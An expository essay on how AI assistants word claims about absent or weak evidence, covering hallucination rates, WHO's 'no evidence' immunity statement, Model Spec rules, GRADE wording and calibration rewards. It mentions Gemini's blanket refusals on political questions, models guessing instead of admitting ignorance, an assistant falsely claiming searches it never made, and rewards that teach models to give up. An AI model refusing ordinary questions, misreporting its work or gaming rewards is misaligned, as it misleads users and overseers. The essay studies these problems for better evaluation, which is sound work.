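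### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know a fact. The "hallucination rate" on the firm's test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, is the share of questions on which the model guessed, out of those it didn't answer correctly.

The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly, rather than admitting ignorance, on the questions it doesn't answer correctly, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that it gets 60% of all questions wrong. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on six and admits ignorance on four has a rate of 60%. A model that answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly on six and admits ignorance on 54 has a rate of only 10%, even though it gave the same number of wrong answers. To work out how often a model will mislead you, you would also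 need its accuracy.

The test also doesn't show how a model describes weak evidence. A model that rarely guesses at facts could still exaggerate the result of a small trial that it remembers correctly.

### How people read hedged answers

Users generally can't see how confident a model is, so they have to judge from its words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans estimated how likely each answer from three older models was to be right. When they saw the models' usual explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy.

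People were also poor at telling good answers from bad ones. When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, they were more confident in the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, so the models had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

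Other participants saw explanations that began with phrases like "I am not sure" or "I am sure", which strongly affected their confidence. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that adds three paragraphs of background to a doubtful claim may therefore make the claim more convincing.

Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People judged the answers more accurately in those cases, though still not as well as the models did. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, presumably because someone can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

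In a later experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three ways of displaying a model's uncertainty with a baseline and found no significant differences in people's confidence in the answers. Average confidence was between 3.44 and 3.62 out of 5 in all four groups. A small effect is still possible. The large effect of "I am not sure" may depend on stating the uncertainty in plain words.

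Hedges can also make text harder to read. Liao and colleagues gave four PhD students GPT-6 Astra's revised paragraphs, and the students had more trouble reading the heavily qualified versions than the polished ones. They rated the writers' certainty at 3.38 out of 5 in the qualified versions and 4.35 in the polished ones. They understood both equally well, but ordinary readers might not persevere with the qualified versions.

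### Conspiracy theories and autism myths

The same assistant can be firm on one subject and evasive on another. For *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in November 2024. The chatbots usually contradicted claims that the US government had carried out the 9/11 attacks or that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, but they were mostly non-committal about who was behind the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

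FitzGerald and colleagues consider the chatbots' answers about the Kennedy assassination too lax, partly because people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others. But they accept that questions about the assassination remain open. They recorded whether a chatbot took a position without assessing whether the evidence justified one, so some non-committal answers may have been fair.

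Google's Gemini replied to 36 questions, mostly political ones, with nearly identical messages saying it couldn't help at the moment, an extreme form of the stock hedge. A user could not have told from these messages whether a rumour was absurd or plausible.

Asked about Hurricane Milton, Gemini said there was "no scientific evidence" that anyone had engineered or controlled it. It then called the idea a conspiracy theory, but its opening was much too weak. A far better reason to reject the claim is that nobody has the technology to create or steer a hurricane.

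AI models' mistakes about autism seem to depend on the type of myth. In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) put 28 true and false statements to 178 people in Spain and to versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from 2025. They report that the models did well on widely debunked claims, such as that screens cause autism, but worse on claims about autistic people's emotional and social lives, such as that they have no empathy.

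The paper's main result, that the models made more errors than people (44.8% against 36.2%), is doubtful. Its results for individual statements imply a human error rate of about 24%. Across true and false statements together, an average of 37% of people agreed with each statement. That is close to the reported 36.2%, so the calculation may have counted agreement with true statements as errors. The paper also doesn't list the models' results for each statement, so the difference between types of myth is hard to check.

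The user's tone may also matter. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was serious or the user sounded anxious, which is when users most need to know how good the evidence is.

### Where these habits come from

A company should expect a model to guess if it trains the model to do well on tests that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with a one in five chance of being right will average 0.2 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. This arithmetic doesn't show how much of any model's guessing comes from grading.

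Human raters may also encourage overconfidence. Companies commonly train models on people's judgements of which answers are better, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites research showing that people trust a confident tone more, even when the answer is wrong. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models became biased towards confident wording after this kind of training, and people rated answers lower for expressing uncertainty. This is fairly direct evidence about how models answer questions, but nobody has shown that the same effect explains why they strengthen claims when they rewrite a text.

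Models may also copy the habits of their training texts. Science journalists often drop hedges, while radiologists use them carefully, which could explain why models changed the certainty of scientific findings more often than that of radiology reports. But Belem and colleagues found that journalists changed the certainty of 24% of the findings and the five main models changed 44% to 75%, a gap that imitation can't easily explain. The comparison is rough because the journalists were not doing quite the same task.

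Even a model that copied its sources accurately could repeat their exaggerations. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) points out that copyright and paywalls can leave a model with only a paper's abstract. In the animal studies that Farrar and colleagues examined, the change from "not significant" to "no effect" often happened in the abstract.

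Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen the claims they already believe. They found almost no relationship between a model's opinion of a claim and how it changed the wording.

None of this explains why GPT-6 Astra hedges so much. Training models to be cautious is an obvious possible cause, and Gemini's identical refusals on political questions look like a deliberate policy. Automated grading could have a similar effect. Liao and colleagues had two AI models review the revised paragraphs, then removed only the unsupported qualifications and had the same models review the result. The average overall score fell by 0.82 points out of 10. Some of that drop may be due to other content lost in the cuts, since scores fell further when more words were removed. But a company that used graders like these in training would reward hedges that readers mostly don't need. Liao and colleagues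 could not see how OpenAI trained its models, so they don't know whether this happened.

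## Choosing words that match the evidence

On 24 April 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a two-page brief, *“Immunity passports” in the context of COVID-19*. Some governments had suggested testing people for antibodies to the virus that causes Covid-19, so that those who tested positive could travel or go back to work. WHO thought this was a bad idea. It wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered and had antibodies were protected from a second infection, and that sentence made the news.

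WHO's claim was true in the narrow sense of "evidence". According to UN News (2020), WHO also stated that "no study has evaluated" whether antibodies to this virus protect people from catching it again. But *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (Brown and de Barra, 2023) points out that readers could take the claim in two ways. It could mean that scientists had looked for immunity and hadn't found it, so there probably wasn't any, or that they hadn't looked yet, so there might be.

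The next day WHO posted a clarification because its tweets about the brief had "caused some concern". It said it expected most infected people to develop an antibody response that would give them some protection, but didn't yet know how strong the protection would be or how long it would last. No new study had settled the matter since the brief, so WHO's experts had presumably expected some protection when they wrote it. The brief's best-known sentence left out that expectation, which people recovering from Covid-19 would have wanted to know.

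The Independent's headline on 26 April for Woodward (2020), in *Coronavirus*, was "'No evidence' recovered patients are immune to re-infection". Science Focus' *Coronavirus* had a better headline, which was that there was "not enough evidence" to support immunity passports. A passport scheme is safe only if nearly everyone who tests positive is immune, and WHO had good reason to doubt that. A recovered nurse who wondered whether she was likely to catch the virus again needed only a best guess, which the same evidence could support even though it was too weak to justify the scheme.

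WHO could have written: "Most people who have had Covid-19 will probably have some protection against catching it again. We don't know how much or for how long, and antibody tests aren't reliable enough yet, so governments should not issue immunity passports." This wording makes the case against passports just as strongly. SIREN, a study of hospital workers in England, later found that people who had already had the virus were 84% less likely to catch it over the following months, although newer variants reinfected many people.

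### Can a true statement be dishonest?

"There is no evidence that this supplement works" is literally true if nobody has tested the supplement. The argument that literal truth isn't enough goes like this:

1. It is dishonest to use a true statement to give someone a belief that you know you can't support.
2. In some settings, people who hear "there is no evidence that P" will predictably conclude that P is false.
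3. So in those settings, it is dishonest for someone who knows this, and has no good grounds for denying P, to say only that there is no evidence.

Most people accept the first premise in everyday life. Brown and de Barra give the example of someone selling a car that has often broken down. A buyer asks whether it has had any mechanical problems in the past year, and the seller replies that it drives very smoothly and handles well. That may be true, but the seller is using it to try to mislead the buyer, which psychologists call paltering.

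Paltering has to be intentional, and misleading someone by accident isn't deception. But Brown and de Barra also count an action as "non-honest" if the speaker doesn't care enough about avoiding distortion. That is a fair standard for anyone who answers questions for a living. A pharmacist who knows that customers keep misunderstanding a sentence but goes on using it can't call each misunderstanding an accident.

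Saying there is "no evidence" for a claim can mislead someone even if the belief they form is true. Someone told this about an untested supplement may conclude that it doesn't work, and may well be right, since many supplements do very little. But they would have concluded the same about an untested supplement that works, so they are more confident than they should be.

The second premise is less certain because it depends on how readers behave, and nobody seems to have settled it by testing the bare sentence on readers. In the closest study, Park and colleagues found that readers treated the verdict "lack of evidence" much like "false". Not all readers hear the phrase as a denial. Specialists know that it can mean "nobody has looked", and people who share Scott Alexander's suspicions may take it as a sign that the claim is about to come true. Readers are most likely to hear a denial when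 they know little about the subject, trust the speaker and aren't told what search was done. Many people who ask an AI assistant about their health are in that position.

A defender of the phrase "no evidence" can reply that readers share the responsibility for understanding it. The phrase doesn't mean "false", adults can learn the difference, and no writer can prevent every wrong inference. This is a good reply when the writer has supplied the information that the phrase leaves out. If an assistant says that nobody has tested a supplement and the user still concludes that it failed a test, the mistake is the user's.

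However carefully users read "there is no evidence", they can't work out whether the assistant searched or what it found. The assistant knows this, and adding "but nobody has tested it" takes only five words. Readers also reasonably expect a speaker to tell them what matters. Brown and de Barra describe a study of a website where the American Diabetes Association listed "myths", including that people with diabetes can't eat sweets or chocolate. Many of these statements were false only on a technicality, and people who read the list ended up knowing less about diabetes than before.

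Brown and de Barra list the WHO statement as an example of "eliding absence of evidence with evidence of absence", which they group with other ways of misrepresenting the scientific support for a claim. They argue that the ambiguity allowed WHO to suggest that immunity was unlikely without predicting it. They don't call the statement a lie or paltering, and they say only that such practices risk being non-honest.

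WHO had a motive to make people pessimistic, because it worried that those who assumed they were immune "may ignore public health advice", as it wrote near the end of the brief. But it corrected the impression within a day, which it had little reason to do if pessimism was its goal. So the sentence was misleading, but probably not meant to deceive. More likely, experts who were thinking about passports didn't notice how it would sound to everyone else.

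It is harder to say whether an AI model intends anything, but this argument doesn't depend on that. The company that makes an assistant can show the assistant's answers to a few hundred people and ask what they concluded. If most of them think an untested treatment has failed a test, and the company changes nothing, it is knowingly misleading its users.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

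Both companies publish rules that bear on this. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the rules now follow five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that answers that a claim is "not supported by credible reporting" without having searched gives a false impression of what it did.

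According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an earlier revision in August clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". Models need to treat false premises differently from unsupported ones. When Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture of Nicolás Maduro, nothing the model had learned supported the premise, and the model treated it as false.

An older version, OpenAI (2025), listed expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. It also told models not to mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding, and the fact that nobody has studied a claim is information of that kind. But OpenAI didn't want models to hedge everything. It ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, and a confident wrong answer last.

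Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That would be a serious weakness in examples of no-evidence statements. A model would learn more from an example about the DTaP vaccine and autism, where "not proven" and "not ruled out" are both true and both misleading, than from one about whether the Earth is flat, which any model can answer.

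In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to create false impressions, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implications. This covers the misleading use of "there is no evidence" almost exactly. Anthropic also wants Claude to express as much confidence as the evidence supports, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies.

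The CDC's page on vaccines and autism shows why the last rule is needed, even if it may seem to encourage cranks. An assistant that only repeated the agency's position would have changed its answer on 19 November 2025, when the CDC rewrote the page, even though no new study had made a link more likely. It makes more sense to treat an official statement as evidence, usually strong evidence, and to check what it is based on. An assistant that disagrees with an agency should tell the user so and explain why, because the user may well find the agency's page next.

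林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that OpenAI's new Spec keeps objectivity as a strong default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't assume they want one. A parent who sounds suspicious of vaccines should therefore get the same account of the evidence as one who doesn't.

OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the new Spec. Its rules are also very general. "Be truthful about what you are uncertain about" doesn't specify which words a model should use when it has found two small trials and a blog post. Medical reviewers have worked on that problem for much longer.

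### How medical reviewers word their findings

Cochrane and many other organisations use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high". Reviewers lower the rating if there are problems, such as badly run trials, conflicting results or too few participants. Santesso and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, recommend standard wording for each level. For a treatment that is meant to reduce pain, it would look like this:

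| Certainty of evidence | Studies suggest a worthwhile benefit | Studies suggest an effect near zero |
|---|---|---|
| High | It reduces pain | It results in little to no difference in pain |
| Moderate | It probably reduces pain | It probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | It may reduce pain | It may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

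The table omits the phrase "no evidence of an effect" because it can describe very different results. Suppose reviewers separately pool the trials of two nasal sprays meant to prevent colds. People who used the first spray caught 2% fewer colds, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% fewer to 1% more. People who used the second also caught 2% fewer, but the interval runs from 40% fewer to 60% more.

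Neither result is statistically significant, so a reviewer could write "no evidence of an effect" about both. But the first spray clearly makes little difference, while the second might prevent two colds in five or cause many extra ones. The standard wording distinguishes these results. Cochrane's handbook warns reviewers not to confuse "no evidence of an effect" with "evidence of no effect", a mistake Altman and Bland criticized in 1995.

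The handbook also describes a less obvious mistake. Reviewers who hope that a treatment works may write that the trials were "too small to detect" a benefit, but describe an equally uncertain harm as "no significant increase". Cochrane suggests that they imagine the results reversed and check whether they would use the same words. An assistant could use this test on almost any doubtful claim. The CDC's page on vaccines would fail it badly because it sets a lower standard for evidence of a link than for evidence against one.

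GRADE wording has limits as a model for assistants. It describes what the studies show, while a user usually wants to know how likely the claim is, all things considered. In 2003, for example, there would have been nothing to rate for parachutes by GRADE's standards. Ordinary readers also may not understand the phrases. Holst and colleagues found a clear benefit only for plain language. Assistants should make the same distinctions as reviewers but express them in everyday words.

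Braithwaite's 2013 warning to doctors about the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest" came with a proposal for what to say instead. He wanted doctors to choose between four statements:

- The scientific evidence is inconclusive, and we don't know what is best.
- The scientific evidence is inconclusive, but my experience or other knowledge suggests a particular answer.
- This has been proven to have no benefit.
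- This is a close call, and the risks exceed the benefits for some patients but not for others.

WHO needed the second statement in April 2020, and Balan needed it from the oncologist. It lets an expert admit that there are no good studies and still give an opinion. An assistant has no clinical experience, but it has a great deal of other knowledge and should use it in the same way. The fourth statement is about what to do rather than what is true, so it applies only when the user has a decision to make.

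### Wording for each situation

Each of the five situations from the start of this reference needs its own sentence, in which the assistant should say where it looked, what it found and what follows from that.

| Situation | Recommended wording |
|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the claim | "I searched [places] and found no studies of this. Judging by [what we know about similar things], it is [likely/unlikely]." |
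| People have looked, but could easily have missed it | "I found [studies] in [places], but they were too [small/short/narrow] to tell, so this is still an open question." |
| A good search found nothing | "I checked [places], which would almost certainly mention this if it were true. They don't, so it is probably false." |
| There is contrary evidence | "No. I checked [sources], and they show [finding], which means this can't be right." |
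| There is some evidence, but less than the standard requires | "I found [evidence] in [places]. That isn't enough for [purpose], but it does make the claim [slightly/much] more likely." |

An assistant answering from memory should replace "I searched" with "I haven't searched, but I don't know of any". In the fourth row, it should weaken "can't be right" to "is very unlikely" if the contrary evidence is good but not overwhelming.

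Suppose a user asks whether a lavender-scented eye mask prevents migraines. An assistant could answer "There is no evidence that lavender eye masks prevent migraines" in any of the five situations. Here are five better answers, with studies invented for this example.

When a claim appears to be untested, an assistant could say, "Nobody seems to have tested this. I searched PubMed and a register of clinical trials and found no studies of scented masks for migraine. I doubt they prevent attacks. Strong smells trigger migraines in some people, so if you want to try one, I'd suggest starting with a few minutes."

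When a study could have missed a real effect, the assistant might say, "We don't know yet. The only trial I found on PubMed had 24 people, lasted two weeks, and found no clear difference. Most participants would have had only one or two migraines in that time, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit."

After a good search, the assistant might say, "Probably not. The manufacturer says that a large trial in 2019 proved that the mask works. I searched the trial registers, PubMed and the company's own list of publications, and found no such trial. A company with a result like that would almost certainly have published it."

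When the evidence contradicts a claim, the assistant can say, "No. I found two large trials that gave people either a scented mask or a plain one for six months. Both groups had the same number of migraines, and the results rule out all but a tiny benefit."

When there is some evidence, the assistant could say, "It might help. In the one trial I found on PubMed, people reported about one fewer migraine a month, but they knew which mask they had, which may have affected their reports. Doctors wouldn't recommend it on that basis, but it's cheap, so it may be worth trying for a month or two."

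A user who reads only the first sentence of any of these answers will get roughly the right idea. The answers also lead to different decisions. Someone might buy the mask after reading the last answer, but probably wouldn't after reading the one before it.

The "good search" answer is the easiest to get wrong. It is right here because the manufacturer claimed that a particular trial exists, and that trial would appear in obvious places. If the user had asked only whether the mask works, finding no trials in those places would usually mean that nobody had run one, and the "untested" answer would be right.

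### Objections

Users complain about unnecessary caveats, and in March 2026 OpenAI updated one of its models partly to reduce them, citing user feedback. But more accurate wording doesn't always make an answer longer. "Nobody has tested whether the mask prevents migraines" is one word shorter than "There is no evidence that the mask prevents migraines". When an honest answer needs another sentence, the assistant can usually make room by cutting background that the user didn't ask for.

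Readers also disagree about length. Hirschberg, Seidel and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence-based health information from the users’ perspective*, analysed group discussions in which 94 people in Germany commented on health leaflets and summaries of research. Some wanted more detail and numbers, while others wanted shorter texts. Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can give a short answer first and explain the studies if the user asks.

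Admitting uncertainty can create false balance by making a silly claim sound like one side of a debate. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people believed false headlines more when an AI fact-checker said it was unsure about them. An assistant can avoid this by saying how likely the claim is before describing any doubt, and by mentioning only doubts that could matter to the user. For example, it could say "This is very unlikely, although nobody has tested it directly." Saying "Some experts say yes and others say no" would suggest a debate, and it would be false if the experts who say yes are a tiny minority.

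Some people also quote caveats in bad faith. The CDC's page used a caveat from the 2012 review of DTaP in an argument that the reviewers had not made. People can just as easily misuse a screenshot of an assistant's answer. The assistant can make this a little harder by putting the conclusion and the caveat in one sentence, so that the caveat is visibly incomplete when quoted alone. For example, it could say "DTaP is very unlikely to cause autism, even though few studies have looked at that vaccine in particular".

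A determined person can still quote a statement without its caveat. But if the speaker leaves the caveat out and a critic finds it, the speaker appears to have been hiding something. Bare no-evidence statements are also easy to use against the people who made them. *Heuristic*, the LessWrong essay that recommends "no reason" as a test, opens with links to official statements from the pandemic as proof that health authorities were bumbling. Most people who ask an assistant a question want to know the answer, and it would be wrong to give them a worse answer because someone else might misuse a better one.

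The best-supported objection is that people want a verdict. About three quarters of the texts that Hirschberg and colleagues studied described some of the evidence as insufficient or uncertain, and many readers found this frustrating. They disliked phrases like "it might be", and several wanted a clear recommendation. One asked, "what can I actually do myself now?" Another was worried by how little the studies showed and said they wouldn't feel safe starting the treatment.

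The readers were volunteers with more education than the average German, and most were reading about conditions they didn't have, so the study can't show how common such reactions are. Some reactions were positive. Admitting that the evidence was weak sometimes made readers trust the text more. Some readers couldn't see why a text about a skin infection described treatments that it concluded had no benefit, but one reader planned to mention this if a doctor prescribed them.

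Part of the frustration probably arose because the institute that wrote the texts deliberately avoided making recommendations, so as not to steer readers. That may be right for a public body writing for everybody, but an assistant is talking to one person, who can say what they have already tried and how much they are willing to spend. Saying only "we don't know whether it works" is not enough. Most people want a verdict like "we don't know whether it works, but it's safe and costs very little, so you could try it for a month." Hirschberg and colleagues also recommend that health information make clear whether the evidence is insufficient or whether studies have shown that a treatment lacks support. Readers can act much more confidently in the second case.

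### When to say "no"

An assistant should say that a claim is false when the evidence against it is so strong that the remaining doubt wouldn't affect anyone's decision. If a user asks whether 5G phone masts spread Covid-19, the assistant should say no, because viruses can't travel on radio waves and the disease spread in countries that had no 5G. "There is no evidence that 5G spreads Covid-19" is true but much too weak, because it suggests that evidence might still turn up and doesn't explain why it won't.

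The assistant can honestly say "No, the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism" even though no study can exclude a tiny effect, because people don't take an ordinary "no" to mean that any effect is impossible. If the user asks how sure scientists are, the assistant can explain how small an effect the Danish study could have detected.

An assistant can also answer "no" based on a complete record. If the official results list every candidate in an election and a name isn't there, that person didn't stand.

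Many rumours combine a claim the assistant should reject with one it shouldn't. Someone who asks whether Covid-19 was "a Chinese bioweapon that leaked from a lab" is asking two questions. The assistant can answer that the virus was almost certainly not a weapon, and that an accidental leak is possible but unproven. Even the US intelligence agencies that suspect a leak agree that the virus wasn't a weapon. If the assistant just said "no", it would dismiss the leak along with the bioweapon theory, as newspapers did in 2020. Saying only "we don't know" would make the bioweapon theory sound far more plausible than it is.

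## Training and measuring honest wording

A company can test whether its assistant chooses its words this carefully by checking whether the wording of its answers fits the state of the evidence. It can also check whether people who read the answers end up believing what the evidence warrants.

An answer can pass either check and fail the other. If nobody has tested the lavender eye mask, "There is no evidence that it prevents migraines" passes the first check but may fail the second. If an assistant falsely claims to have searched three trial registers and they contain no relevant trials, its readers will still end up with about the right belief, although it rests on a search the assistant made up.

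### Do the words fit the evidence?

To check the wording, testers need questions whose right answers they already know. The pairs that Min and colleagues built are a good example, because both questions in a pair come with the same facts and only the coverage differs. An assistant that always answers "no" or always answers "I don't know" therefore fails half of the questions. Their models only had to pick one of two labels, but a test of wording would let the assistant answer freely. It would also include questions for the other situations in the wording table, such as weak supporting evidence.

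If every complete list in such pairs comes with the words "this is the complete list", a model can pass by looking for the word "complete". Min and colleagues therefore wrote some passages that mention a complete source without establishing that the facts shown come from it. They also rejected pairs in which the list was obviously about something else, such as a different year.

Another AI model then usually marks the thousands of free-form answers, and these judges also have trouble with missing evidence. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three AI models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then split a sample of the articles into separate claims. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared each claim with Wikipedia or other selected websites and marked it "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient".

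They explain that a judge without special instructions confuses evidence that doesn't mention something with evidence that refutes it. They therefore told theirs that if the evidence doesn't mention something, the verdict is "insufficient" and "NEVER" "refuted". They gave it worked examples too. In one, a source says only that a school is in Paris and offers art programmes, which doesn't refute the claim that the school opened in 1920. Their software also changed "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the judge's explanation contained a phrase like "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

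In a random sample of GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% without enough evidence to decide. If the judge had counted missing evidence as refutation, the study could have reported that nearly a third of the claims were false.

Even with the rule, "refuted" was the hardest verdict to get right. In a small check of 33 Wikipedia-based verdicts of each kind, a person agreed with 82% of the "refuted" verdicts and 94% of the "insufficient" ones.

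But the rule is too strong when a search was complete. Suppose an article claims that a band released four albums, including one called *Harbour*, and the evidence is a complete official list of three other albums. The claim about *Harbour* is false, but the rule requires "insufficient" because the list doesn't mention *Harbour*. If the judge correctly judged the claim false and explained that the list "does not mention" the album, the software would change the verdict to "insufficient".

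This probably did little harm in the study itself, because an encyclopedia article leaves out most of what is true about its subject. It would do more harm in training, where an assistant would lose marks for saying "no" when a complete record justified it, and would learn under-closure.

A better rule would let the judge mark a claim as refuted if the evidence either contradicts it or is complete for the question and doesn't include it. The judge would then have to work out what the evidence covers, which the models in Min and colleagues' experiments did badly. Testers can avoid this problem by using constructed pairs, because they know what the evidence in each pair covers. They can tell the judge the right conclusion and ask only whether the answer expresses it. A program can also compare what the assistant says it searched with its search record, which would catch the invented trial registers.

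### Health benchmarks

Medical tests of AI models already include something like this check. The best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as a set of 5,000 health conversations that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to develop. The doctors wrote criteria for a good reply, and a model's score depends on how well its replies meet them. One of HealthBench's seven themes is how to respond under uncertainty.

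The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but averages can hide serious failures. According to the same survey, performance dropped by a third in the worst cases, and models still did not reliably ask for information they needed. Those results are now old, but a model can still raise its overall score without getting any better at distinguishing an untested treatment from one that has failed its tests.

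Criteria about uncertainty can also reward stock hedges. If a user asks about a treatment with little research behind it, a doctor may reasonably award points for saying that the evidence is limited. A model that says this about every treatment will earn those points too. Pairing conversations would prevent this. In one, nobody has tested the treatment, and the reply earns points for saying so and loses points for saying that the treatment doesn't work. In the other, five large trials have found no benefit, and the reply loses points if it calls the evidence limited.

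### What do readers end up believing?

Doctors' criteria can be used to judge a reply, but they don't measure what a patient would conclude from it. Researchers have to ask readers to find that out.

Suppose an assistant answers questions about two herbal extracts. It found nothing in a good search on the first and nothing in a poor search on the second. By the formula given earlier, the warranted belief that the extract works is 4% for the first and 29% for the second. Some people read "There is no evidence that this works" about each extract, while others read answers that describe the searches. Everyone then estimates how likely each extract is to work. The readers' figures in this table are invented for illustration.

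| What people read | Belief in extract 1 (4% warranted) | Squared error | Belief in extract 2 (29% warranted) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no evidence" | 10% | 0.0036 | 10% | 0.0361 |
| An answer describing the search | 5% | 0.0001 | 30% | 0.0001 |

The squared error is the square of the difference between the two probabilities, so large mistakes count for much more than small ones. The bare sentence does fairly well for the first extract and badly for the second.

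Even cleverer readers would have no reason to believe different things about two unfamiliar extracts if they saw the same sentence about each. Their best single estimate would be 16.5%, halfway between 4% and 29%, which gives a squared error of about 0.016 for each extract. They can do better only if the answers show how the two searches differed.

Researchers should calculate the error for each reader and then take the average. If the correct answer is 4%, and half the readers say 0% while the other half say 8%, the group's average is correct even though every reader is wrong by four points. The warranted figures assume that readers start out thinking the extract has a 30% chance of working, so researchers need either to tell readers how often such extracts work or to ask what they believe beforehand.

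For most real claims, nobody can calculate an exact warranted belief. Researchers could instead choose claims that later studies have settled, give the assistant only the earlier evidence, and compare readers' beliefs with the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose 4% of claims like the first one turn out to be true. Readers who say 10% will have an average squared error of 0.042, and readers who say 4% will have 0.0384. The difference is 0.0036, the same as in the table, so in the long run this method favours the same answers as comparing beliefs with the warranted figures. But detecting that difference reliably would take a few hundred such claims.

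### Rewarding accurate confidence

A company can also use these scores in training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the kind that scores well. A score that counts only right answers encourages guessing.

A proper scoring rule changes that. It is a way of marking forecasts in which a forecaster gets the best average mark by stating the probability they actually believe. The squared error is one such rule, known as the Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, give an answer, and then state its confidence as a number. The reward was:

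reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 30%, it gets 0.51 when it is right and −0.09 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.09. If it states 90%, it gets 0.99 or −0.81, for an average of −0.27, so overstating its confidence lowers its expected score.

The reward also encourages the model to choose the answer most likely to be right, because when the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is the square of its chance of being right.

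The training questions suited the problem of missing evidence because each needed facts from two paragraphs, and Damani and colleagues had removed one or both paragraphs in two thirds of cases. After training, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for a model rewarded only for right answers. The two models' accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On mathematics, the gap fell from 26 points to 10.

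The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar material. On six other sets of questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 21 points with the new reward, 46 with the ordinary one and 40 before training. The remaining 21-point gap matters because assistants often get unfamiliar questions.

Others have since built on the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, describes training that also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning. These methods train a model to attach a number to its answer, but an assistant still has to turn a number like 4% into words that a user will understand as "probably not".

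### Rewards that teach a model to give up

A model can get a perfect record by giving a useless answer and stating that it has no confidence in it, much as a weather forecaster could by predicting only that the sun will rise.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with different rewards and found that some rewards teach models to do this. The table shows how often one of the models, Qwen 2.5 3B, answered correctly after training. The first two columns cover questions from which the researchers had removed some of the source material.

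| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions | Easy maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Right answers and the Brier score | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Right answers and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The second row is the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Doubling the Brier score to put more emphasis on honesty means that giving up earns a higher average reward than answering whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. For example, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.12 if it answers as well as it can and states 30%, but gets 0 if it answers "Unknown" with zero confidence. This is why accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions.

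Tan and colleagues worked out the conditions a reward must meet so that a model never gains by giving up. Most of the rewards that met them kept accuracy close to the top row, but a model trained with one of them solved only 33.1% of the easy maths problems. The conditions concern what a perfectly trained model would do, and real training can go wrong in other ways. The faulty reward did no visible damage on another set of maths problems, so a company that tested it only on those would have missed the flaw.

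Another approach is to give some credit for "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit can cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But with too much credit, the model will stop trying to answer.

How much a model should hedge depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which varies by question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose including the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "I don't know" earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If wrong answers lose no points, it should always make its best guess. A model that always guesses will therefore do badly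 under the first rule, as will one that hedges everything under the second.

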